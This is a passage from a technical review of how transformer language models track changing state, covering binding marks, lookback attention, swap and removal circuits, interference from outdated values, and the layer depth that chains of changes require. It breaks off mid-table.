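Tang and colleagues suspect that explicit names also make models more likely to wait for the question. "Move the key to Box 2" names the key, and the answer to the question already appears in the text, so the model can collect the relevant names at the final position without any intermediate state. An Othello move names only the square where the new disc lands, and the model must work out from the board which other discs flip. This explanation is plausible, but Tang and colleagues did not test it by changing only the names. Othello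 and the box task differ in training as well as names, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

Whether the question comes first may also matter. If a text opened with "What will be in Box 2?", a model could track only that box as it read. In the box task, the question always comes last, so a model that updates at each change has to track all seven boxes.

Two experiments on Qwen2.5-7B in Merin (2026), *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, fit this idea. One used the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", with a real city in place of X. The prompt never names the country. Merin replaced the vector at the end of the city's name with the vector for a city in another country, and the answer changed to that country's capital in 82 to 84 percent of prompts. So the model used information about the country from the vector at the city's name, and the earlier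 words had already made the question clear by that point.

In the other experiment, the model read two equations, one of the form a = k ± b and one that gave b as the sum or difference of two digits, and then a question about a. Merin replaced the vectors in every layer at all five positions between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. If the model had computed b early and stored it at those positions, the answer should have changed to fit the new b. It did in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs, while replacing the vectors at one of the original digits changed the answer in 88 to 90 percent. The model was apparently still working from the digits. But recalling a country and doing arithmetic differ in other ways too, and Merin does not draw a general rule from the contrast.

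Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) report an apparent counterexample in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained a small GPT-2 on artificial school maths problems in which some quantities depend on others. At the end of a problem, before the question, their probes predicted with about 99 percent accuracy whether one quantity depended on another, even for quantities irrelevant to the answer. They conclude that the model works out all the dependencies before it reads the question.

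Their method leaves the timing uncertain. To specify which two quantities the probe should compare, they added both names to the end of the text and read the vector after them. The added names work much like a question, so the model could have worked out the dependency when it reached them. A comparison with an untrained model shows that the ability comes from training, but it doesn't show when the model uses it. The quantities also never change, so even a firm result would concern fixed relations rather than updates.

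### Could the probes have missed an updated state?

The evidence that models wait for the question in the box task is largely that linear probes failed, but such a failure can be misleading, as it was with Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues found that linear probes on that model's vectors were wrong about more than 20 percent of squares at every layer, only slightly better than in an untrained model. They concluded that any record of the board had no simple linear form.

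Nanda and colleagues then probed the same model, replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player at that move. Linear probe accuracy rose from 75 percent to 99.6 percent. A black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, so no single direction in the vectors stands for "black" throughout the game. When the researchers added the directions for the new labels to the vectors, the model's predictions followed the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 without the added directions.

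Tang and colleagues' global probes could have the same weakness. They work only if the model links each object's name to a box number in the same way in every text. A model might instead record that the third object mentioned is in Box 4. The probe for "apple" would then find no consistent signal, because the apple comes third in one text and eighth in another.

Merin found another way for a probe to miss information that is present. Merin made ten copies of a maths problem that differed in one digit, took the vector at the last token of each, and subtracted the average of the ten vectors, so whatever remained had to come from that digit. A probe trained on these differences identified the digit with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three of four models, and higher in the fourth. Ordinary probes, which use the vector from one problem at a time, scored 0.12 to 0.27, where chance is 0.10.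 Training on 45,000 problems raised the best of these scores only to 0.52.

This warning applies less strongly to the box task. Merin's problems varied widely in wording, but when prompts differed only in their numbers, ordinary probes read the digits with an accuracy of at least 0.96. Box texts are closer to this second case because they use a few fixed sentence patterns. The local and mention probes also succeeded on the same vectors where the global probes failed, so probes could read at least some information from those vectors.

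A stronger test would replace whole vectors, as Merin did with the equations, because that requires no guess about how the model encodes the state. In the box task, a researcher could take two texts that differ only in an early change to Box 2 and swap the vectors between them at all later positions before the question. The answer should change to match the other text if those positions held the updated contents and the model used them, but stay the same if the model relied on the early sentence instead.

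Even this kind of test can leave some uncertainty. When Merin used pairs of problems with different answers, the replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8 percent of cases, mostly through the equals sign just before the answer. Some information was therefore passing through the positions in between, but Merin could not tell whether it was an early answer or a copy of the digits. The probes on the box task likewise suggest that CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B probably wait for the question, but the models may also make a partial update earlier, in a form the probes could not detect.

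## How later positions combine old records with changes

A model that hasn't worked out a box's contents before the question must do so at the end of the text. In the running example, the second sentence places the coin in Box 2 and the third places the key there, but the first still places the key in Box 1. The model can't edit or delete that record. It has to find the sentences that matter for Box 2, combine them, and keep the outdated one from affecting the answer.

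### Marks that link an object to its place

Finding the right sentence requires some link between each object and its box. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied such links in texts where nothing changes. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model must name Bob's city. They found that the model marks each person and the corresponding country with matching binding IDs. It adds one vector to its representation of "Alice" and a corresponding one to "France", and uses a different pair of vectors for "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, it selects the country whose binding ID matches his.

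In symbols, the representation of country a in pair k is

f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) depends only on the country and b(k) only on the pair. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors of the first-mentioned countries over many texts, and likewise those of the second-mentioned countries. The countries varied, so the difference between the two averages is an estimate of b(2) − b(1). By adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's, they exchanged the two marks and left everything else alone. They did the same with the people. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the original answer.

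| Marks exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of marks makes the model pair each person with the wrong country, and swapping both restores the original pairs. Replacing the estimated difference with random vectors left accuracy at 97 percent or higher, so the effect depends on the direction of the change. The marks also matter more than the words' positions. The answers hardly changed when Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two people traded places.

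Models also use methods other than binding IDs, as Feng and Steinhardt themselves describe for one question-answering task. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, reports that marks based on order work well for entities near the beginning or end of a text but become unreliable in the middle. There the models depend more on two other signals, one that matches the word paired with the answer and one that points directly to the answer.

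### Looking back for the content

A mark is useful only if a later position can use it to fetch something. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe this mechanism, which they call a lookback, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The model copies a piece of reference information to two positions. One copy, the address, sits next to content that may be useful later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later position that needs the payload. In attention, the pointer shapes the query, the address shapes the key, and the value carries the payload. Because the pointer and address match, the dot product of the query and key is large, and the later position attends to the position that holds the payload.

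In the test stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. Llama-3-70B assigns numbers to the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance, and answers with two lookbacks. In the first, the final position uses the numbers of the character and container in the question to retrieve the matching drink's number. In the second, it uses that number to retrieve the word for the drink.

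Prakash and colleagues confirmed this with activation patching. Suppose the drinks in a story are beer and coffee, in that order, and the right answer is "coffee". A second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so that its right answer is its first drink, "tea". The researchers copied the vector at the final position of the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers the vector meant something like "the first drink", and the model looked up the first drink in the story it was processing.

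Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would favour this arrangement because a model that reads from left to right has no information about the question while it processes the earlier text. Storing an address next to each possibly useful item takes much less work than answering every possible question in advance, so the model labels its records as it reads and combines them later.

Lookbacks can also retrieve information that changes how an earlier part of the story applies. Some of the stories add that one character can see what the other does, so that character knows about the second drink. The model marks the sentence about visibility. When it processes the question and answer, it looks back to that sentence to retrieve information about the observed character, and the records of who filled what stay unchanged.

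### Following a swap

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) examines a real state change. Boxes R, S and T initially contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy, respectively. The text then swaps the contents of R and S, and the question is what Box R contains. The answer is the sock, although the text explicitly places it only in Box S.

Oh and Demberg propose that when two boxes are swapped, models keep the original pairs and change the number they look up. Each box starts with the same number as its object, so a swap of boxes i and j can be written as a function ρ, with ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for every other box. An eager model could instead store new pairs at the swap, with the sock in R and the rabbit in S.

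| Box in the question | Original number | Number after the swap | Object stored under that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 2 | sock |
| S | 2 | 1 | rabbit |
| T | 3 | 3 | toy |

The last column comes entirely from the original description. The swap changes only how the model finds that information, so the model never has to edit an old record.

To test this, Oh and Demberg traced three items separately through Gemma-2-9B: the box in the question, the other box in the swap, and the object that answers the question. For each item, they made pairs of texts that differed only in that item, such as a sock or a cup in Box S. They copied vectors from the first text into the second, one position and layer at a time, and recorded where this restored the first text's answer.

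In the later layers, information about the object went from its original mention to the final position without passing through the box labels. Vectors for the two boxes had little effect at their first mentions and a clear effect only after the swap sentence. If the model had rebuilt the full state at the swap, information about the sock should have reached the answer through an updated record of Box R.

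They also compared two positions. Copying the vector at the full stop after the swap had a limited effect, and only for the box that the original question was about. Copying the vector at the final colon, just before the answer, had a stronger effect for all three boxes. So the model has some information about the swap before it reads the question, but does most of the computation at the end. The pattern was the same with five boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap.

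### The heads that carry out the swap

Oh and Demberg next used path patching to look for the attention heads responsible. This method replaces only what one head passes to another, so it can show whether that connection matters. They started from the answer and worked backwards in five stages, then removed heads that contributed less than 1 percent. The table lists the groups of heads in the order information passes through them.

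| Group | Apparent role | Heads left in Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| E | Records the box's identity at its mention in the description | 0 |
| D | Carries this information along the path from the swap | 1 |
| C | Uses it to find the earlier position that now applies | 9 |
| B | Reads the resulting number and selects a record | 17 |
| A | Fetches the object and raises its score | 11 |

These 38 heads are 5.7 percent of the model's 672. To test whether they were sufficient, Oh and Demberg replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages and ran the model on 300 new examples. The remaining circuit had an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads, which is no better than guessing among three objects. But the circuit's average margin in favour of the right object was only 2.76, compared with 8.87 for the full model, so the other heads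 also contribute.

Group E lost all its heads in the last step. Other parts of the layer may have already added the information it was supposed to write to the vectors, and averaging a head's output doesn't erase what they added. The roles of the groups come from earlier work on boxes whose contents never change. Oh and Demberg used these roles as a guide to interpretation, so each role needs its own test.

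They tested Group B's role by copying its attention pattern, but not the content it retrieved, from a second text into the model's run on the original text. In the main test, the second text described Box S before Box R, so its answer was in the first record instead of the second. If Group B selects the record, the copied pattern should direct the model to the first record in the original text, which contains the rabbit. The score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79, where scores are the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities for the next word. In the control, the second text had different objects but kept the answer in the same place. Copying the pattern raised the score for "egg", an object from that text, by only 0.26. Group B therefore passes on the location of the record and very little about its content.

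In a further experiment, Oh and Demberg estimated the direction that stands for each number in Group B's queries and keys, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done with whole representations, and used these directions to change the numbers. Shifting the query from one number to another drew attention to the wrong record and raised the wrong object's score by 4.25 relative to the right one. Shifting only the keys raised it by 3.51. When they shifted both, query and keys matched again and attention returned almost to normal, but the wrong object still gained 1.57, compared with 0.48 for a random shift. The query shift changed which record got the most attention in only 47 percent of cases. The estimated directions therefore capture an important part of the signal but probably not all of it.

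Other models have similar circuits that differ in their details. In Gemma-3-12B, 83 of 768 heads gave an accuracy of 0.91, compared with 1.00 for the full model. In Llama-3.1-8B, 40 of 1,024 heads gave 0.84, compared with 0.99. In the Llama models, shifting the query had little effect, and shifting both the query and the keys did not restore normal attention, so these models seem to hold the numbers mainly in the keys.

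A swap is unusually convenient because each box has one object before and after, so changing one number is enough to find the answer. The move in the running example leaves one box empty and puts two objects in the other, which no exchange of numbers can produce. Oh and Demberg did not study additions or removals.

### Adding an object to a box

Tang and colleagues did study such changes in the box task. Suppose the description puts a peach in Box 1 and a later sentence says "Put the watch into Box 1". The model now needs both objects, which are in separate records. They used path patching on CodeLlama-13B and found one circuit that promotes the peach and another that promotes the watch. Each circuit has four groups of heads, again lettered backwards from the answer.

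For the watch, the Group D heads act first. At the "1" in the put sentence, they attend to the sentence and connect the watch with the box. At the "1" in the question, the Group C heads attend to the earlier "1" and retrieve the watch's order number. At the final "the", the Group B heads read that number from the "1" in the question and pass it to the Group A heads, which attend to "watch" and raise its score. The model processes the peach similarly, starting from the description.

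The two circuits share many heads in Groups A and B but few in Groups C and D. The Group D heads still have much the same function in both circuits. When Tang and colleagues swapped one group at a time between the circuits, Group D was the most interchangeable. Both circuits also transmit order numbers in the same part of the representation. The model therefore seems to treat an addition as another entry of the same kind as the original description, rather than merging the two into a new list.

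On texts with a single addition, CodeLlama-13B usually listed either the original contents or the added object, and seldom both. The first object it named was correct 91 percent of the time, but its complete answer was correct only 19 percent of the time. The circuits explain how the model finds its first object, but not how it could keep track of what it has already named and go on to the rest.

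### Removing an object

Removals are harder to trace because the right behaviour is to leave a word out. Tang and colleagues first measured how a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" changed the scores of different objects. The scores of most objects in the text went up, perhaps because the sentence makes it clearer that the answer should be an object. The removed object gained the least and therefore fell in the ranking. It also fell, though not as far, when the question was about a different box.

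This suggested that the model marks the object as removed everywhere. To find the mark, Tang and colleagues trained 700 probes, one for each combination of seven boxes and 100 objects, to tell whether the object had never been in the box, was in it, or had been removed from it. In the lower layers, the probes could detect the removal at two places in the sentence, the object and the box number.

They then erased the directions that the probes had used, one layer at a time. Erasing them at "jar" in the removal sentence made the model name the jar again. Erasing them at the box number did not, nor did several stronger changes there. The model thus uses a remove tag on the object, although a more specific signal is available three words later.

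The causal mask helps explain why the tag is so crude. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the word "jar" comes before the box number, so the vector at "jar" can record that the jar is removed, but not from which box. At the "2", the model has the full instruction, but the signal there is weaker for operations later in the text, while the signal at the object stays fairly constant. Tang and colleagues always put the object before the box. A sentence such as "From Box 2, remove the jar" would let the model make the tag specific, so it would be a simple test of this explanation.

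For a move, the model combines the two methods by adding a remove tag to the object and a signal like the one for an addition to the number of the destination box. In "Move the key to Box 2", the tag would be on "key" and the signal on "2", both in the new sentence. The first mention of the key has no tag, so the model must connect the tag with the old record when it answers.

### Failures that the tag predicts

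In the original task, each object exists only once, so removing it everywhere gives the same answer as removing it from the right box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of text in which the two differ, with 300 examples of each:

- The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0. The question is about Box 3.
- There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0. The question is about Box 3.
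- The text removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. The question is about Box 0.

A model that tags the object everywhere should wrongly leave the object out in all three. The table shows how often this error occurred and, when it did, how often erasing the tag in the best single layer brought the object back.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B omits object | Llama-3.1-70B omits object | CodeLlama-13B repaired | Llama-3.1-70B repaired |
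|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two objects with the same name | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The two-pill case is the clearest evidence because the correct answer isn't in doubt and erasing the tag repaired about three quarters of the failures in both models. A removal from the wrong box is more ambiguous, since a reader might think the writer meant Box 3 and got the number wrong.

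When the text put the object back, the prediction failed for the larger model. That model made the mistake in about three of 300 texts, so its repair rate of 50 percent means very little. CodeLlama-13B often made the mistake, but erasing the tag seldom fixed it. Tang and colleagues point out that this case also requires the model to put the removal and the addition in the right order, which the tag can't do.

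Researchers do not yet know how the final position reads the tag. Tang and colleagues tested whether this reading works through order numbers, as additions do, by copying the removal sentence's vectors between texts. The copying changed the answer as predicted in at most about 15 percent of cases.

### The old record stays readable

All these methods leave the outdated record in place, where any later position can still use it. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) measured this in eight models, using dialogues with 304 changes in which a user revises a detail of an earlier request. A probe at the mention of the old value could still distinguish it from the new one with an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.90 (chance is 0.5). At the mention of the new value, accuracy was 0.89 to 0.94.

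The old mention also continued to affect the models' predictions. Dokme and Heck built pairs of dialogues in which the same value appeared at the same position and a final remark either confirmed or replaced it. They then stopped later positions from attending to that value. On average, this lowered the value's log-probability relative to its rival by 14.66 when it was still current and by 6.31 when it was out of date. Some drop is expected in both cases because the model has lost its only mention of the value. The difference shows that an outdated record had less influence than a current one, but still had a considerable effect.

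This reliance on the newer information can fade. Right after a change, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four of the models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention.

### Many old records against one current one

The problem gets harder when a value changes repeatedly. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that every entry in the key-value cache takes part in every attention computation, and that there is no mechanism to inhibit selected entries. A low score can make an entry's weight tiny, but softmax never makes it zero, and many small weights add up.

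Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, analyze this with a one-layer model that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Suppose there are k old values with equal scores, and the current value's score is higher by g. The current value's share of the attention that goes to these values is

1 / (1 + k·e⁻ᵍ)

With g = 3, the current value gets 95 percent when there is one old value, 67 percent with ten, and 17 percent with 100, even though the current record hasn't changed. To keep the share at 95 percent with 300 old values, the model would have to raise g from 3 to about 8.7. Guo and colleagues also show that recency alone doesn't guarantee a higher score. Under rotary encoding, a common way to give a model information about positions, an older record can score higher than a newer one with the same content.

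Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, measured the effect in a wide range of models. The text gives values to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", and changes each between 3 and 400 times in mixed order. At the end, the model must give the latest value for every category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of changes. The formula above also gives a nearly straight line over the middle of its range, though real models have many layers and need not follow it. Most errors were earlier values of the same category. Telling the models to forget the earlier values or focus on the latest ones helped only slightly.

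More changes also make the text longer, and that length could be the real cause of the errors. Wang and Sun therefore kept the text the same and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent with two categories to below 5 percent with 46. The length of the text can't explain this drop, but the model also had to write a longer answer, which might. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking Qwen2.5-7B about a single variable and comparing texts that reassigned it with equally long texts that didn't. The model was almost perfect when the variable wasn't reassigned. When it was, the model made 333 errors, and 331 of these were old values of the right variable.

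### Why the latest value is harder than the first

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of list and asked for either the first or the latest value of each category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94 percent for both. With 300, it fell to 25 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the latest. Every model did better on the first value. When models got the latest value wrong, 56 percent of their answers were earlier values of the same category, and most of the rest gave no value.

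The causal mask may explain this difference, although Chattaraj and Raj did not test this. When a model processes the first value of a category, it can record that no other value came before. It can't record that a value is the last one, because that depends on text that comes later. The model therefore has to work out the latest value at the question by comparing all the candidates.

The studies disagree about which old values models report by mistake. Chattaraj and Raj found that errors came mostly from early values when there were few changes. Wang and Sun found that, with few changes, errors came from values close to the latest one, and spread to the earliest values only as changes accumulated. The errors that Guo and colleagues recorded also came mostly from recent old values. The tests differ in how many categories change at once and how many the model must report, so they may not be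 measuring the same competition between values.

Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better, but Chattaraj and Raj found almost no relation between model size and accuracy on the latest value. Chattaraj and Raj suggest this may be because their sample contained more models that use only part of their parameters for each token.

Interference is stronger in some models than in others. On a combined score with a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest ones, while the reasoning model o1 scored 186 and 22. Guo and colleagues gave several models texts with 256 old values of one variable. GPT-4o returned an old value in 32 of 36 cases even after brief reasoning, but GPT-5 and Gemini were right every time. The mask keeps the old values in the text, but a model can learn to choose among them.

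### How the wrong record wins

A model can answer with an old value even when information about the current one has reached the final position. Guo and colleagues tested this with dialogues in which a user changes preferences. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, a probe on the last vector before the answer still gave the current value an average probability of 85 percent. With shuffled labels, this figure was at most 6 percent.

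Attention was part of the reason for the old-value errors. In Qwen, old values' share of the combined attention to old and current values was 19.4 percentage points higher in wrong answers than in right ones. To test whether this caused the errors, Guo and colleagues raised the attention scores of the current value's tokens in selected heads and lowered those of the old values' tokens. In five models from four families, this corrected 84 to 95 percent of the old-value errors and preserved at least 98 percent of the correct answers. The size of the adjustment had to suit each text, and a fixed adjustment corrected only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B.

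This confirms the cause, but the adjustment is hardly a practical remedy because a separate program must first identify the current value. That program could instead add a sentence stating the value, which worked better than the adjustment in the Qwen and Mistral models but worse in the Llama and Gemma models.

A model can use an update at first and still return to the old value later. In the small model Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues replaced the attention key of the latest update with one from a text that the model had answered correctly. This fixed 92.8 percent of failures when the question came immediately after the update, but 8.7 percent when the rest of the dialogue came first, including another mention of the old value. Each new mention creates another record of the old value, even if the sentence marks it as outdated. Another test, with Qwen2.5-7B, used a sentence that explicitly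 described the old preference as no longer valid. Moving that sentence closer to the question raised the rate of old-value answers from 14.8 to 36.7 percent.

*Selective Attention Improves Transformer* (2024) describes a change to the architecture that addresses the competition directly by allowing one token to hide an earlier token from all later positions. In a model trained on lists of variable assignments, each new assignment hid the previous ones for the same variable, so the model only had to find the one that remained. It easily learned a general solution, which a standard transformer did not. The old vectors stay the same, as the causal mask requires, but later positions no longer attend to them.

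Hiding old assignments works when the latest sentence about a variable gives its full value, but not in the hardest texts that Guo and colleagues used. These are warehouse and software logs in which 2,048 operations move items among 16 slots, and a typical line identifies the slots that exchange contents but not the items. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the final state correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its other answers were cut off at the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the text listed the final state. To find an item in such a log, a model has to follow it from slot to slot, and each step depends on the result of the one before.

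## How much depth or extra text the recomputation needs

An ordinary program can track items through a series of swaps by keeping one list of contents and overwriting it after each swap. A decoder can't overwrite a stored vector. To build on an intermediate result, it must either use the result in a higher layer, at the same position or a later one, or write it out as text and read it back as new tokens. Long chains of changes therefore use up either layers or tokens.

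### Eight swaps

Suppose five boxes hold one object each, with the key in Box 1. The text then swaps the contents of these pairs of boxes, in this order:

> 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, 1 and 5, 1 and 3, 3 and 5, 2 and 5

The eight swaps move the key to Boxes 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 3, 5 and finally 2. A model that follows the key one swap at a time needs the result of each swap before it can start the next, so it needs at least eight layers.

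A model can also combine the swaps in pairs before it locates the key. Together, the first two swaps move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3, Box 2 to Box 1, and Box 3 to Box 2. For each such rule, the table lists where the contents of Boxes 1 to 5 end up.

| Round | Swaps combined | From Box 1 | From Box 2 | From Box 3 | From Box 4 | From Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
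| 1 | 3–4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 5–6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 7–8 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Under the last rule, the contents of Box 1 end up in Box 2, which matches the step-by-step answer. The combinations within a round don't depend on each other, so one layer can do them all in parallel. After three rounds, the model only has to look up which box the key started in.

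This works because composing swaps is associative, so the grouping doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same. Each round doubles the number of swaps a rule covers, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds. The method reduces the depth needed but not the total work, because every rule has to include all five boxes, not just the one with the key.

Pairwise combination is compatible with the causal mask because it only moves information forwards. The vector at the second swap can take in the first swap, the vector at the fourth can take in the combined rule from the second, and the vector at the eighth can take in the combined rule from the fourth.

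### A lower bound on the number of layers

Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, turn this reasoning into a lower bound. They draw a text as a graph in which each node is the state of an entity at some point, and an arrow links two states if the later one depends directly on the earlier. If the longest path has n arrows, or jumps, the model needs at least

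⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉

attention layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. The proof is by induction. Suppose that after L layers, each vector has information about states up to 2ᴸ − 1 jumps back. In the next layer, it can attend to the state 2ᴸ jumps back, whose vector reaches another 2ᴸ − 1 jumps. Together they cover 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 jumps. Three layers therefore cover seven jumps, and the key's eight jumps need four. This matches the three rounds and one lookup in the example.

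The proof assumes that a layer can connect only states that are directly linked in the graph. Fagnou and colleagues compare this to a linked list, where each item stores only the location of the next. They acknowledge that a model could get around the assumption by gathering information from the whole text in one attention step and processing it in the feed-forward network. They expect this only in models with far more parameters than the task requires, and saw no sign of it in their experiments.

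The assumption matters for the box task. In the graph, "Put the watch into Box 1" depends on what Box 1 held before, so a series of such sentences forms a long chain. But each sentence names its object, and a model can collect the names in parallel. The formula's limit therefore applies only to models that have to follow references from one state to the next.

Fagnou and colleagues tested the formula on small GPT-2-style models trained for two tasks. In the first, most numbers in a sequence refer to the position of an earlier number, and the model has to follow these references back up to 15 jumps, which should take four layers. The second, which should take five layers, is a version of the box task with up to 31 operations, in which moves don't name the objects ("Move the contents of Box H to Box F").

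| Layers | Number chains, accuracy | Boxes, all contents correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | not tested |
| 2 | 77.6% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 97.0% |

These results are consistent with the formula, but other explanations could also fit. Accuracy rises gradually, as it would if many chains were shorter than the maximum. The models with more layers also have more parameters, which could explain some of the improvement.

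### An attention layer that follows whole chains

Fagnou and colleagues also designed a layer that avoids the limit. Let A be the matrix of attention weights, with a row for each position that receives information. A contains the direct links, A² the paths of two jumps, A³ the paths of three, and so on. Their chain attention layer adds them all up:

Y = (1 − γ)(A + γA² + γ²A³ + …)V = (1 − γ)A(I − γA)⁻¹V

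Here V holds the values, Y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the weight given to longer paths, and γ = 0 gives ordinary attention. Fagnou and colleagues use γ = 0.9. With that setting, if every position attends only to the one before it, the value one jump back gets a weight of 0.1, and the value eight jumps back still gets 0.048.

The same formula can be written for a single position i:

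yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(γyⱼ + (1 − γ)vⱼ)

So each position can use the finished outputs of earlier positions in the same layer, which ordinary attention can't do. The causal mask makes this practical because it lets the software compute the outputs from left to right. The outputs at early mentions still don't change when later text arrives.

One chain layer solved the number task perfectly. On the box task with unnamed contents, an ordinary layer followed by a chain layer scored 99.1 percent, better than five ordinary layers, and trained 1.75 times as fast. On the more common wording, where most moves name their objects, the same combination scored 70.6 percent, while five ordinary layers scored 84.6 percent. A chain layer has no feed-forward step between jumps, so it can follow references but can't do an arbitrary calculation at each jump.

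Chain attention brought no gain on general text. After brief further training, GPT-2 had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 21.46 with chain attention and 20.15 with ordinary attention. Ordinary attention had an advantage in this comparison because GPT-2 had used it throughout its original training.

### What small models learn when trained on permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied whether transformers learn to combine changes in pairs. In their task, each token stands for a permutation, which is a rule for rearranging three or five objects. The rules in the table of swaps are examples. The model reads 100 permutations and must give the resulting order after each one. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, mostly Pythia-160M, on this task. Some started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ordinary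 text.

Each model learned one of two methods. In the first, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, the model combines permutations in pairs, so after layer k the vector at each position covers the last 2ᵏ permutations.

The second, the parity-associative algorithm, first computes the parity of the whole sequence. Any permutation can be built from swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The parity of a sequence depends on how many of its permutations are odd, not on their order, so a few early layers can compute it all at once. For five objects, knowing the parity reduces the possible results from 120 to 60. The model then works out the rest by combining permutations in pairs.

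In both the associative and parity-associative models, the share of positions whose state a probe could read rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as pairwise combination predicts. One-by-one updating would add only one position per layer. Probes could read the parity in early layers of the parity-associative models, well before the state itself, but in the associative models they could read it only in the last layer or not at all.

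For the patching test, Li and colleagues used two sequences that differed only in the first permutation. They ran the model on one and, at a single layer, replaced the vectors at the first few positions with those from the other. They then checked how many positions they had to replace to get the other sequence's answer. For the eight swaps, the two ways of working predict different numbers:

| Vectors replaced after | One swap at a time | Pairwise combination |
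|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 8 |

The trained models showed the doubling pattern. In the parity-associative models, some replacements restored everything about the answer except its parity, because the parity information had already moved to the last position.

Li and colleagues found no evidence of one-by-one updating. This was expected for the longest sequences because Pythia-160M has 12 layers, and combining 100 permutations one by one would take 99 steps. Combining them repeatedly in pairs would take seven rounds.

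Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models, which often still got the parity right at lengths where they got the state wrong. Changing only the order of the training examples could change which method a model learned, but training it to predict parity first reliably produced the parity-associative method.

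These small models received the correct state after every change. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) trained transformers with 275 million parameters on texts that gave the state only at the end. Their models didn't fully learn to follow swaps, even at the lengths in their training data. The missing feedback after each change may be one reason, although the tasks differ in other ways. Tang and colleagues found no build-up of states from layer to layer in general language models on the box task.

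### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Pairwise combination needs more layers as the text gets longer, but real models have a fixed number. Complexity theory suggests that a cleverer method could not always avoid this problem. Fixed-depth transformers whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the text can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Under standard conjectures, this class excludes some state tracking, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) explain in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. For example, tracking arbitrary permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. If the two classes differ, no such transformer can do it for texts of every length. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove a similar limit for state-space models, an alternative to transformers. Lee (2026),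 in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, still described the difference between TC⁰ and NC¹ as a conjecture in November 2026.

The limit concerns texts of unbounded length. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that depth proportional to the logarithm of the length is enough. By their calculation, 32 layers can handle sequences of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers can handle about 440,000. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. Widening the layers is a poor substitute, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length.

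The limit also depends on the kind of change. Petty and colleagues distinguish four:

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Set a value once | let x = 4 |
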